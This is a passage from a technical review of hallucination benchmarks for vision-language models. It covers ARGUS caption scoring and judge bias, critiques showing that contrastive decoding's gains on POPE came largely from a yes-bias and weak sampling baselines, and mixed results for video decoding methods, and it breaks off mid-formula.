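The project page for *ARGUS* credits Gemini-2.0-Flash with the "lowest combined cost" but doesn't explain how to combine the two. Other benchmarks do publish a single figure. *AVoCaDO* (2025), for example, reports a "Total" alongside the rates of missed and hallucinated content. The simplest combination is a weighted average:

combined cost = w × hallucination cost + (1 − w) × omission cost

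With equal weights, the original market-stall caption and the shortened one tie at 40%. The shortened caption wins if w is above 0.5, and the original wins if it is below. The corrected caption beats the original at every weight. For FastVid, the pruned model beats the full model only if w is above about 0.62. The weights therefore affect the ranking only when each system is better on one of the costs, which is when people most want a single number to decide between them.

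A combined score used as a training target also affects how the model behaves. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training an image captioner with varying penalties for minor and severe errors. With equal penalties, its captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts. With the strongest extra penalty for severe errors, they averaged 1.32 hallucinations and 0.92 missing facts.

As with yes/no questions, which error is worse depends on the use. Omissions matter more in a searchable video archive, but blind people can't check a description against the picture, so inventions are worse for them. The people who will use the captions, or the organisation deploying the model for them, are therefore better placed than the benchmark's designers to decide how to weight the two errors, and they should decide before they see the results. Papers should publish both the omission and invention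 scores so that readers can apply their own weight.

Even the separate costs count every unsupported sentence equally, however serious the error. Khedia and colleagues found that severity can change how models compare. Of their six models, Muse Spark 1.2 had the second-highest share of overview captions that annotators accepted unchanged, at 72.1%. But on a closer check of shorter segments, it had the highest share of captions with at least one passage that needed an almost complete rewrite, at 16.3%, compared with 5.8% for the most accurate model.

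### True details that the reference leaves out

The judge in ARGUS checks captions only against the reference, so it may count a correct detail, such as a flower in the background, as a hallucination if the reference doesn't mention it. This could affect many sentences, since about two-thirds of the hallucination errors are "undetermined" verdicts. Counting only contradictions would cut the hallucination scores to roughly a third of their published values.

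Rawal and colleagues address the problem partly through the judge's instructions. If a caption says that the lighting stayed the same and the reference doesn't mention lighting, the judge should treat the statement as supported. The same applies to obvious properties, such as an airplane being large, but not to objects that the reference doesn't mention.

ARGUS also reports a study in which 26 graduate students watched clips, read the judge's verdict on each sentence and marked whether they agreed. Average agreement was 91.26%. Because the students saw the verdicts before giving their own opinions, this figure shows how often they accepted the judge's decision and may overstate how often they would have reached it independently. Khedia and colleagues also let reviewers see the first annotator's work, and they explicitly decline to treat the resulting agreement as agreement between independent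 annotators.

Most of the disagreements concerned true details. For about 8 in every 100 sentences, the judge reported a hallucination but the student thought the sentence was supported. If the same rate held for Gemini-2.0-Flash, about a fifth of its apparent hallucinations would be true statements. Rawal and colleagues defend this strictness as suitable for high-stakes uses. However, it penalizes models for including details the annotator missed, which gives developers another reason to shorten captions.

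Other researchers handle extra details differently. The judge in *Frames2LoRA* (2026) penalises them only if they contradict the reference, so it does not catch plausible inventions. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives limited credit to details that the video supports and the reference lacks. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* uses the reference to find points worth checking, then checks them against the image. The same judge found 1.52 hallucinations per caption with the reference and only 0.97 without it, so the reference still helps it decide what to look for.

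Checking captions against the video itself is better in principle, but it requires a judge that can see the video reliably. Khedia and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro watch the clips and count the defects in each caption. The counts scored 0.558 at separating captions that human reviewers had accepted from those they had rejected, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Dependence on the judge

ARGUS tests GPT-4o and also uses it as the default judge. GPT-4o also seems to have written the first drafts of most reference captions. Rawal and colleagues wrote the references for 40 videos themselves. The other 460 apparently come from VDC, an existing captioning dataset for which people checked and corrected GPT-4o's drafts.

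To test whether GPT-4o favoured its own captions when judging, Rawal and colleagues repeated the scoring on 50 clips with four other judges (DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA-3.3 and Qwen-2.5). Their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.92 to 0.97, which is good evidence that GPT-4o's rank doesn't depend on its being the judge. GPT-4o could still have an advantage from the references, because all five judges compared captions with the same texts. Human correction may leave much of a draft intact; in the study by Khedia and colleagues, corrected captions kept a median of 93.5% of the draft's tokens.

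High correlations also don't show that the judges agree on how much a model hallucinates. A judge that added 15 points to every model's cost would leave the ranking unchanged. In *CapProbe* (2026), a test of image captions, three judges ranked three models identically but gave them substantially different scores. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026) found that some judges of audio descriptions are more lenient than others, and recommends using the same judge for every system in a comparison. ARGUS costs from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same judge, and preferably the same version of it.

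The omission cost has been checked less. The student study covered only verdicts on the models' own sentences, and the tests with different prompts reported only the hallucination cost. Omissions may also be harder to judge. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, two judges' counts per caption correlated at 0.54 for hallucinations but only 0.33 for missing facts. Using a second judge would be cheap, since the ARGUS appendix estimates that checking one model's captions for hallucinations on all 500 videos with GPT-4o costs about $6.

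## Contrastive decoding on POPE: where the gain came from

Contrastive decoding methods aim to reduce hallucination by changing how a trained model chooses each word of its answer. They can raise accuracy by several points on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects in still images. Two later studies found that the gain came mostly from models answering "yes" more often and from comparison with a weak baseline. The case involves images rather than video, but it shows in unusual detail how a hallucination score can improve while a model reports more objects that aren't there.

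### Questions about objects

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They took 500 images from MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects, and wrote six questions for each in the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three questions are about objects in the picture and three are about objects that aren't there.

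The benchmark has three versions of 3,000 questions each, which differ in which absent objects they use. The random version uses any absent object, and the popular version uses the absent objects most common across the whole collection. The adversarial version uses absent objects that often appear alongside what the image shows, such as a keyboard when the image shows only a computer mouse. Researchers also build POPE questions from two other image datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA, using object labels from an automatic segmentation tool. A name such as "GQA-Adversarial" gives the image source and the version.

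Li and colleagues use F1 as their main metric. It combines the hit rate with precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right. F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers, so it favours models that lean towards "yes". MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every adversarial question and got an F1 of 66.7%, with an accuracy of 50%. Li and colleagues therefore also report the yes-rate.

They also present POPE as stable, because F1 hardly changed when they reworded the questions in four ways. But they ran this check on LLaVA, which answered "yes" to over 95% of questions in every version. Its F1 would have stayed near 67% under almost any wording, so the check is weak evidence that POPE is stable for models with more balanced answers.

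### Subtracting a degraded view

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Contrastive decoding changes the scores before either procedure. It runs the model on the real input and again on a degraded copy, then combines each token's two scores:

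contrastive score = (1 + α) × z(real input) − α × z(degraded input)

Here z is a token's score, not the inverse normal function used to calculate d′. The strength α is usually 1, and setting it to 0 restores ordinary decoding.

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add random noise to the image. They reason that noise hides the visual evidence, so the model falls back on familiar associations, and that subtracting its scores for the noisy image should remove their influence. (This paper is different from the 2024 benchmark study by Leng, Xing and colleagues.)

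Suppose a model is captioning a photograph of an empty beach. "Surfboard" scores 3.0 and "waves" 2.8, so greedy decoding would choose "surfboard" even though the photograph has none. Adding noise to the image raises "surfboard" to 3.5 and lowers "waves" to 1.5. At α = 1, "surfboard" gets 2 × 3.0 − 3.5 = 2.5 and "waves" gets 2 × 2.8 − 1.5 = 4.1, so the model writes "waves".

Subtraction can also favor nonsensical tokens, because a token that is very improbable on the degraded input loses little. Leng and colleagues therefore add a plausibility constraint, which removes every token whose probability on the real input is below β times that of the most probable token. β is usually 0.1. The constraint involves no contrast, because it uses only the real input.

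The critical studies also cover two close relatives of visual contrastive decoding (VCD). Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) leaves the image unchanged and adds a misleading instruction to the prompt. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the pieces of the image that received the least attention in the model's early layers. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes further variants, including M3ID, which contrasts the model's predictions with those of a language model that receives no image.

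Leng and colleagues report that VCD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 on COCO-Random from 83.3% to 87.7%. They note that the F1 gains for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL came mainly from higher recall (the hit rate). They don't report the false-alarm rate, but it can be calculated from precision and recall. For LLaVA-1.5, it rose from 6.2% to 7.8% on COCO-Random and from 14.8% to 21.5% on COCO-Adversarial.

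### More correct answers and more invented objects

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) attribute the improvement to two causes, one of which is that contrastive decoding pushes answers towards "yes". This helps on test sets where the model says "yes" too rarely. To separate this effect from those of sampling, they compared greedy decoding with and without the contrast.

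They also built two sham methods, which push answers towards "yes" without using any new information about the image. Prompt-Based Adjustment adds the instruction "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. Output Layer Modification changes the answer to "yes" whenever the model gives "yes" and "no" nearly equal probabilities.

The table shows their results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B on COCO-Random. The hit and false-alarm rates are the reference's own arithmetic.

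| Method | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| SID | 87.9% | 42.4% | 80.3% | 4.5% |
| Prompt-Based Adjustment (sham) | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% |
| Output Layer Modification (sham) | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% |

The calculation works because half the questions name an object that is present. Accuracy is then the average of the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate, and the yes-rate is the average of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. It follows that:

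hit rate = accuracy + yes-rate − 50%

false-alarm rate = yes-rate − accuracy + 50%

With VCD, the model's false-alarm rate rises from about 2.1% to 7.8%, or from roughly 32 to 117 false "yes" answers on the 1,500 questions about absent objects. The model also finds about 130 objects that it previously missed, so overall accuracy on this object hallucination benchmark rises by 1.5 points even though hallucinations more than triple. Discriminability (d′) falls from about 2.75 to 2.46.

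Output Layer Modification came within about a point of VCD's hit rate and produced far fewer false alarms. It was more accurate than VCD in all nine comparisons across three models and the three COCO versions, and Prompt-Based Adjustment was more accurate than SID in eight of nine. If a method scores no better than a sham, its score isn't evidence that it uses visual information, though it may still do so.

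#### Why subtraction favours "yes"

The push towards "yes" arises because noise mostly makes the model answer "no". When Yin and colleagues gave the model only VCD's noisy images from COCO-Random, its yes-rate was 28.2% and its accuracy 76.7%. That implies a hit rate of 54.9% and a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. The noise hid real objects without making the model invent more of them, contrary to the rationale for subtracting it. (Their corresponding figures for SID can't both be right: a yes-rate of 23.6% on balanced questions caps accuracy at 73.6%, but they report 79.0%.)

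In an invented example, "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 3 on the real image. On the noisy image, "yes" falls to 0.5 and "no" stays at 3. With α = 1, "yes" gets 2 × 2 − 0.5 = 3.5 and "no" gets 2 × 3 − 3 = 3. The answer changes from "no" to "yes" whether or not the object is really there.

Leng and colleagues found that POPE performance falls as noise increases and took this as a sign of more hallucination. But performance would also fall if the model missed more objects.

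#### Where the same push lowers the score

On GQA-Adversarial, LLaVA-v1.5-7B already answered "yes" to 54.0% of questions. VCD raised this to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. The false-alarm rate, calculated as before, rose from 23.1% to 35.3%. SID lowered accuracy to 79.9%. VCD was less accurate than greedy decoding in all 12 comparisons, which covered GQA and A-OKVQA, two sizes of LLaVA, and three versions of each question set.

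The labels for these two datasets usually come from automatic segmentation. If the tool missed some objects, a few of the extra "yes" answers may have been right. But VCD also lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 83.6% to 81.9% on COCO-Adversarial, where people labelled the objects.

Yin and colleagues argue that VCD's effect on accuracy depends on whether the extra "yes" answers bring the model closer to an even balance. That doesn't fully explain the results, because on A-OKVQA-Random VCD moved the 7B model's yes-rate from 45.1% to 52.0%, closer to half, yet accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.8%. VCD seems to make the model worse at telling present objects from absent ones, as well as changing its answer bias.

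The losses extend beyond POPE. MME tests perception and reasoning, while NoCaps and LLaVA-Bench score written answers. CHAIR checks captions against a list of labelled objects. CHAIR-S is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, and CHAIR-I is the share of all mentioned objects that are absent.

| Test | Better direction | Greedy decoding | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME perception | higher | 1,475.1 | 1,389.9 | 1,396.4 |
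| MME cognition | higher | 349.6 | 294.6 | 304.1 |
| CHAIR-S | lower | 21.6 | 25.4 | 24.9 |
| CHAIR-I | lower | 7.2 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| NoCaps | higher | 83.8 | 81.2 | 81.9 |
| LLaVA-Bench | higher | 65.7 | 64.6 | 64.9 |

Yin and colleagues suggest that MME offered no gain because the model had no initial bias there for the method to correct.

### A weak baseline and a helpful constraint

The other explanation concerns sampling. Leng and colleagues compared sampled answers with and without VCD. Sampling is a poor choice for yes/no questions because the model sometimes outputs an answer to which it assigned a low probability. In tests by Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 87.1% on COCO-Random with greedy decoding and 83.6% with sampling.

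The plausibility constraint removes much of the error that sampling introduces. In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked whether an image contains a cell phone and assigns 91.2% to "no", which is correct, and 8.8% to "yes", so ordinary sampling gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, the constraint removes any token below 9.12%, leaving only "no". If "yes" and "no" share all the probability, the constraint forces the greedy answer whenever the less likely one has under 1/11, or about 9.1%, and otherwise the answer is still random.

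Yin and colleagues then applied the constraint without any contrast. On COCO-Random, this raised sampled accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4%, while full VCD reached 87.8%. Full VCD was 4.2 points above the sampling baseline but only 0.7 points above ordinary greedy decoding.

On GQA, where the model's answers were closer to balanced, the constraint alone added between 1.2 and 1.6 points across three models, and VCD added between 1.3 and 2.8. (The paper's text puts the constraint's effect at about 2.5%, but its table doesn't support that figure.) Depending on the comparison, the constraint matched roughly half to nine-tenths of VCD's gain, a large share but less than the "nearly all" that Yin and colleagues claim.

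The choice of baseline also helps explain the conflicting results on MME. Leng and colleagues reported gains with sampling. When Yin and colleagues used sampling, VCD raised the perception score from 1,282.1 to 1,361.7, but the constraint alone raised it to 1,392.4. Greedy decoding scored higher than both, at 1,475.1.

A change in a model's bias toward answering "yes" can raise F1 and look like progress even when accuracy stays the same. On A-OKVQA-Adversarial with sampling, VCD left the 7B model's accuracy at 74.8% but raised F1 from 76.2% to 77.6%, while the yes-rate rose from 55.9% to 62.8%.

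### Testing whether the correction tracks hallucination

Overall scores can't show whether a correction acts on the right questions. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta et al., 2026) examined this inside LLaVA-v1.5-7B using 9,000 COCO questions. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output stage to the intermediate state at each layer, to see which answer the model favoured at that point.

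They recorded the margin, which is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", on both the real and the degraded input. The difference between the two margins is the shift that contrastive decoding adds when α is 1. They then selected the model's "yes" answers, of which about 260 were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. A useful correction should push the hallucinated answers away from "yes" more strongly than the correct ones.

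The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the correction pushes a randomly chosen hallucination away from "yes" more strongly than a randomly chosen correct answer. A correction unrelated to hallucination would score 0.5. The table gives results at the output layer, with shifts in log-odds.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Mean shift on hallucinations | Mean shift on correct answers | Hallucinations pushed further towards "yes" |
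|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 (0.49–0.55) | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 (0.60–0.67) | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 (0.66–0.72) | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's shift is almost useless for telling hallucinations from correct answers, and it pushes nearly all of the hallucinations towards "yes", which is the wrong direction. ICD pushes hallucinations away from "yes" on average, but the shift is tiny compared with the median margin of 3.16. SID pushes both hallucinations and correct answers towards "yes", though it pushes the hallucinations less.

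The model's internal states contained better information about whether the object was present than these corrections used. Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier on those states, and by layer 8 it predicted the object's presence with an AUC of 0.958. VCD's average shift on hallucinations stayed small through the first 12 layers and peaked at layer 19. The degraded runs also kept much of the information about the object's presence, so subtraction cancelled part of it.

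The null result might have meant only that the test was insensitive, so Bendre and colleagues tried the test on an artificial correction built from a classifier's estimates of whether the object was present. This correction scored an AUC of about 0.89. They also found that the test could detect a selective component 9 to 24 times smaller than the shifts the three methods produced.

This is strong evidence against VCD's proposed mechanism in this model. The conclusion that the correction is "unrelated to hallucination at every layer" goes too far for ICD and SID, whose AUC intervals exclude 0.5. SID's average shifts on the two groups differ by 1.5 log-odds, which could help if a stricter threshold offset the general push towards "yes". The AUC test also leaves out questions the model first answered "no", where a push towards "yes" creates new hallucinations.

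#### The constant-shift control

In another experiment, covering all 9,000 questions, Bendre and colleagues replaced each method's correction with that method's average shift, adding the same number to every yes/no margin. This constant contains no information about any individual image, so it can change only the answer threshold.

| Method | Accuracy with the real correction | Accuracy with its average applied to every question |
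|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| ICD | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| SID | 85.89% | 86.43% |

Greedy decoding scored about 85.5%. The best constant reached about 86.9%, higher than any of the contrastive methods. Bendre and colleagues chose this constant using the same questions they scored it on, which gives it a slight advantage. The averages in the table don't have this advantage, since nobody chose them for their accuracy.

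Variation from question to question lowered accuracy for VCD and SID but raised it by 0.11 points for ICD. The pooled results also agree with the COCO-Random example. VCD's yes-rate rose from 41.2% to 48.2%, which implies that its false-alarm rate rose from 5.7% to 13.2%.

VCD shifts the margin by different amounts on different questions, so Bendre and colleagues' description of the shift as a "uniform translation" doesn't quite fit their figures. If VCD's average shift of +1.23 covers all the questions, the shift on those first answered "no" must average about −0.4, compared with about +3.6 on those first answered "yes". These differences between questions don't improve VCD's answers.

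### Captions, greedy decoding and random noise

A caption has no single yes/no threshold, so Bendre and colleagues tested captioning separately on 500 COCO images. The table gives CHAIR-S, the percentage of captions with at least one invented object. VCD, SID and the constraint alone use sampling with β = 0.1.

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
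| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rate for every model. On Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the constraint without contrast did better than VCD or SID. But on LLaVA, SID did slightly better than the constraint alone, so the constraint doesn't fully explain SID's improvement there.

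Small gaps in this table may be due to chance, since the standard error is about 2.2 points with 500 captions and a rate near 50%. CHAIR covers only 80 types of object and does not penalise omissions, so a lower rate might partly reflect shorter or vaguer captions, as in the ARGUS example of the market stall. The absolute rates also depend on the set-up. Greedy LLaVA captions score 50.0% here but 21.6% in the tests by Yin and colleagues.

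In another control, Bendre and colleagues kept the plausibility constraint but replaced the contrastive correction with random noise of similar mean, spread and range. Averaged over three runs on LLaVA, CHAIR-S was 57.2% with VCD's correction and 51.4% with noise in its place. For SID, it was 51.8% with the real correction and 51.5% with noise. Random noise contains no information about which objects are in a picture, so the detailed pattern of VCD's correction seems to have made these captions worse, while SID's made no clear difference.

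They also found that, among the object words the models wrote, every correction method raised the scores of hallucinated objects more often than it lowered them. This result may exaggerate the problem, because a word with a raised score is more likely to appear in the caption.

Analyzing the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step avoids most of this selection effect. In seven of the nine combinations of model and method, the correction moved the scores of most real and hallucinated object words in the same direction. The clear exception was SID on LLaVA, which raised the scores of 58.7% of real object words and lowered those of 61.2% of hallucinated ones, as intended. The effect is modest and appears in one model, but it is the best evidence in the study that a contrastive correction can contain some useful information.

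### The case for contrastive decoding

The critical studies tested only models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the layer-by-layer analysis covers one model on one benchmark. Larger models may respond differently to degraded input. Neither study tested InstructBLIP, which gave Leng and colleagues their most favourable result. On COCO-Random, InstructBLIP's hit rate stayed at about 79%, while its precision rose enough to imply that false alarms fell from 17.8% to 10.3%. A push towards "yes" can't explain that drop, but less random sampling combined with a push towards "no" could. Checking this would require a greedy baseline.

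Later methods also use different contrasts. *Mask What Matters* (2026) proposes one aligned with the objects in an image and reviews others that contrast instructions or internal activations. *CRoPS* (2026) tries to address two suspected causes of hallucination together. The results for VCD, ICD and SID don't show that these later methods, or contrastive methods built for video, fail. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still describes contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination.

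*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) uses the same baseline as earlier work, comparing sampled outputs on POPE, again with α = 1 and β = 0.1. The method's gain over regular decoding could therefore include the effect of the constraint. Its advantage over VCD is harder to attribute to the constraint, because VCD uses it too.

Rebalancing can also be useful in itself when misses matter more than false alarms. LLaVA-v1.5-7B missed almost a quarter of the objects on COCO-Random, and VCD reduced that to 15%. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) explicitly treats balance as a goal and reports how far the yes-rate is from the correct share, along with accuracy and F1.

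At the rates in the COCO-Random table, however, VCD makes fewer errors than greedy decoding only if more than about 40% of questions ask about an object that is present. VCD is also slower than ordinary sampling (550 seconds versus 215 in the timings in *CRoPS*), whereas adding a constant to the yes/no margin takes almost no extra time.

### Controls for a claimed gain

The experiments suggest controls that researchers could apply to other mitigation methods. Each control tests a specific explanation for a method's gain other than the model becoming more faithful.

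| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Compare the method with greedy decoding | The original baseline was weak |
| Apply any added constraint without the main mechanism | The constraint produced the gain |
| Add one constant to every yes/no margin | The method only moved the answer threshold |
| Replace the correction with noise of similar size | The details of the correction don't matter |
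| Test on data where the model leans towards "yes" and data where it leans towards "no" | The gain depends on the model's initial bias |

For yes/no benchmarks, the constant-shift control is especially informative because it takes little compute and gives a baseline that a proposed method should exceed. Researchers should choose the constant on separate questions and fix it before the final test. If a model's token scores aren't available, an instruction that favours "yes" or "no" can be used as a rougher substitute. For captions, the closest equivalent is to compare methods at the same caption length or coverage.

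The greedy baseline is equally easy to add. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) applies every intervention it compares to greedy decoding and reports F1 alongside CHAIR. Its method reduced CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 47.9% to 24.2%, with F1 close to the best baselines. Unlike VCD's original gains, this reduction can't come from making sampling more like greedy decoding.

*CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark for contrastive decoding, reports hit and false-alarm rates along with the yes-rate, and varies the plausibility constraint separately. Yin and colleagues recommend counting the correct answers that a method turns into wrong ones. A net gain of 45 answers might come from 45 corrections or from 130 corrections and 85 new errors.

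The software that scores the answers also needs checking. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) found that one scoring rule compared the probabilities of two tokens that LLaVA-1.5-7B never produced in 9,000 answers. The model wrote "Yes" and "No" with a preceding space, and these are different tokens from the ones in the rule. Correcting the rule raised F1 on COCO-Adversarial from 76.1% to 82.2% and lowered the yes-rate from 76.0% to 45.2%, although the model's answers hadn't changed.

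That 6.1-point difference exceeds the adversarial gains in five of the six mitigation papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed. None of the six states how it converts generated answers into "yes" or "no", so the comparison doesn't show that any particular gain is false. Jayakumar and Thilak also ran their own model at reduced numerical precision, which makes its score hard to compare with published baselines. Papers could settle the matter by publishing the generated answers and the conversion code.

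## Video mitigation methods scored on several benchmarks

Researchers have adapted contrastive decoding to video, and many now test their methods on several benchmarks. A gain on one benchmark often doesn't come with a gain on another. In a comparison from October 2026, three decoding methods raised the EventHallusion scores of all four models tested but lowered their VideoHallucer scores.

### Weakening the video

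Contrastive decoding for video can use a weakened copy of the video that loses the course of events but keeps the objects visible. Temporal contrastive decoding (TCD), which EventHallusion introduced with its benchmark in 2024, removes frames from that copy.

Suppose a clip shows a cook cracking an egg into a bin. A few scattered frames show a kitchen, a cook and an egg, so from those alone the model will probably predict that the egg goes into a pan. Subtracting those predictions should make "pan" less likely and favour "bin", which the model can infer only from the full sequence.

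MotionCD uses a reversed copy of the video for contrast. MACD masks objects and frames, adjusting the masks until the model predicts the wording of the question poorly. DINO-HEAL strengthens the visual features in regions that a separate image model marks as important, without using contrast.

ARP-CD, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, leaves the frames alone and alters the numbers that represent them inside the model. It starts from attention, the weighting that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. At the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to predict the first word of its answer, ARP-CD measures the share of attention that goes to the video, m. It then calculates how m would respond to a small change in each number and shifts the numbers in the direction that lowers it. After several such steps, it has a copy of the video's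 representation that

maximises −log m, with the total change at most ε times the typical size of the numbers.

ARP-CD uses this copy as the weakened input for every word of the answer. Because of the extra calculation, it took about 3.8 times as long as plain decoding on VideoHallucer with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 6.3 times as long with Video-LLaVA.

### Four models on four benchmarks

Cai and colleagues compare ARP-CD with plain decoding and the four other methods on VideoHallucer, EventHallusion and two multiple-choice tests of general video understanding, Video-MME (2,700 questions) and MVBench (4,000). ARP-CD scores best in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and second in three. If all six decoding methods were equally good, each would lead in about three combinations. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain ARP-CD's result, although the combinations aren't independent because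 they share questions and models.

The table shows the change from plain decoding in percentage points.

| Model | VideoHallucer | EventHallusion | Video-MME | MVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +1.50 | +11.25 | +0.63 | +0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1.34 | +3.09 | +1.07 | +0.33 |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | +4.02 | +11.81 | +6.72 | +0.20 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | −0.69 | +19.27 | +7.15 | +0.93 |

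The two large gains on Video-MME come from models that started at 26.2% and 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Such models could improve by no longer favoring one answer letter, so these gains may not reflect better understanding.

Results on the two hallucination benchmarks differ most for LLaVA-NeXT. All five methods score below plain decoding on VideoHallucer, but on EventHallusion, ARP-CD reaches 52.2%, 13.64 points above the next best method.

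The older contrastive methods show a similar split on every model. Each cell below lists the change on VideoHallucer first, then the change on EventHallusion.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Video-LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCD | −2.99 / +2.81 | −0.34 / +2.11 | −0.93 / +1.40 | −1.90 / +1.97 |
| MotionCD | −10.16 / +3.23 | −7.57 / +3.51 | −3.84 / +13.22 | −3.81 / +1.55 |
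| MACD | −2.20 / +0.70 | −4.63 / +1.97 | −0.20 / +2.53 | −3.20 / +5.63 |

Several of these changes are small enough to be chance, but all 12 cells have the same pattern. MotionCD raises scores by up to 13 points on EventHallusion but makes every model worse on VideoHallucer, so a paper that used only one of these benchmarks could have reached the opposite conclusion from a paper that used the other.

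#### Controls on ARP-CD

Cai and colleagues also test whether ARP-CD needs its carefully chosen change to the video's representation by replacing it with a random change of the same size. On VideoHallucer, the random change raises Video-LLaVA's score from 27.9% to 29.2%, about a third of the gain from ARP-CD, which reaches 32.0%. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the random change scores slightly below plain decoding. ARP-CD also beats a control that removes the same amount of attention without altering the representation.

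Another test measures whether the subtraction favours the right answer over the strongest wrong one. On average it does, while the controls average close to zero or below on VideoHallucer. If the questions are balanced between "yes" and "no", a constant push towards "yes" would cancel out, which would make this result more encouraging than the corresponding evidence for VCD on images. But the average effect is tiny. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VideoHallucer, it is 0.0175 in log-odds at a strength of 1, enough to move an answer from 50% to 50.4%. The corrections to individual questions must vary much more than this to have changed the scores as they did.

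ARP-CD always chooses the highest-scoring token. If plain decoding did too, the plausibility constraint can't have caused the gain, because the model's most probable token always passes the constraint. The comparison lacks the constant-shift control described for POPE.

### What could explain the split

EventHallusion has 397 videos. Of these, 109 show only rare events, 193 mix rare and common events, and 95 are paired with misleading questions about events that the video doesn't show. Cai and colleagues score models on 409 yes/no questions across all three groups and 302 free descriptions of videos in the first two. A language model, gpt-5.6-luna, judges whether each description agrees with the annotated event. The overall score is the share of all 711 items that the tested model gets right.

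Descriptions therefore make up 42% of the score, whereas VideoHallucer contains only yes/no questions. With LLaVA-NeXT, ARP-CD raises the number of correct items from 234 to 371. Cai and colleagues publish only the combined score, so the 137 extra items could be mostly descriptions, mostly yes/no answers or a mixture. Scores from other papers can't show the split, because the same model's results differ between tests. Unmodified Video-LLaVA gets 191 yes/no questions right in the tests by Gao and colleagues, but only 166 items of both kinds in those by Cai and colleagues.

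Question format can't be the only cause, because a similar split appears when Gao and colleagues use only the yes/no questions. TA-AE, which edits the model's internal activations, lowers LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on VideoHallucer from 38.0% to 32.6% but raises it on EventHallusion from 48.7% to 67.0%. Gao and colleagues' own method, ViSSRes, adds 0.3 points (three pairs) on VideoHallucer and 19.8 points on EventHallusion.

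Answer bias is another possible explanation. The right answer to a question about an event that never happened is "no". If "no" is right for most of the 409 questions, a method that makes models answer "no" more often would raise the EventHallusion score, but could easily lower the score on VideoHallucer, where half the answers are "yes". TA-AE and ViSSRes bring both of their test models to between 64% and 68% on EventHallusion. If two-thirds of the answers were "no", a model that ignored the video and always answered "no" would also score about 67%. Neither paper reports how many of the correct answers on EventHallusion are "yes" or how often its models answer "yes", although both are easy to count.

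One result counts against this explanation. DINO-HEAL moves LLaVA-NeXT's yes-percentage difference on VideoHallucer from +0.15 to −0.18, a large shift towards "no", but LLaVA-NeXT's EventHallusion score rises by only 0.2 points. The same shift may not have occurred on EventHallusion.

The benchmarks may also differ in how much prior knowledge helps. Contrastive methods subtract the predictions a model would make from weak visual evidence, and those predictions are often wrong about rare events, the main subject of EventHallusion. Two of VideoHallucer's question categories go beyond what the video shows, and together they account for 40% of the average that Cai and colleagues use. General knowledge may help on those questions, and subtracting it would then lower scores. This seems the most natural explanation for the 12 opposite results, but confirming it would require yes-rates and scores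 for each category.

### Reading a small gain

On VideoHallucer with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ARP-CD leads the next best method, DINO-HEAL, by 48.01% to 47.31%. The lead of 0.70 points is about seven pairs out of 976. To judge it, a reader needs to know how many pairs have different outcomes under the two methods. Each pair counts +1 if only ARP-CD gets it right, −1 if only DINO-HEAL does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gain, g, and its standard error is:

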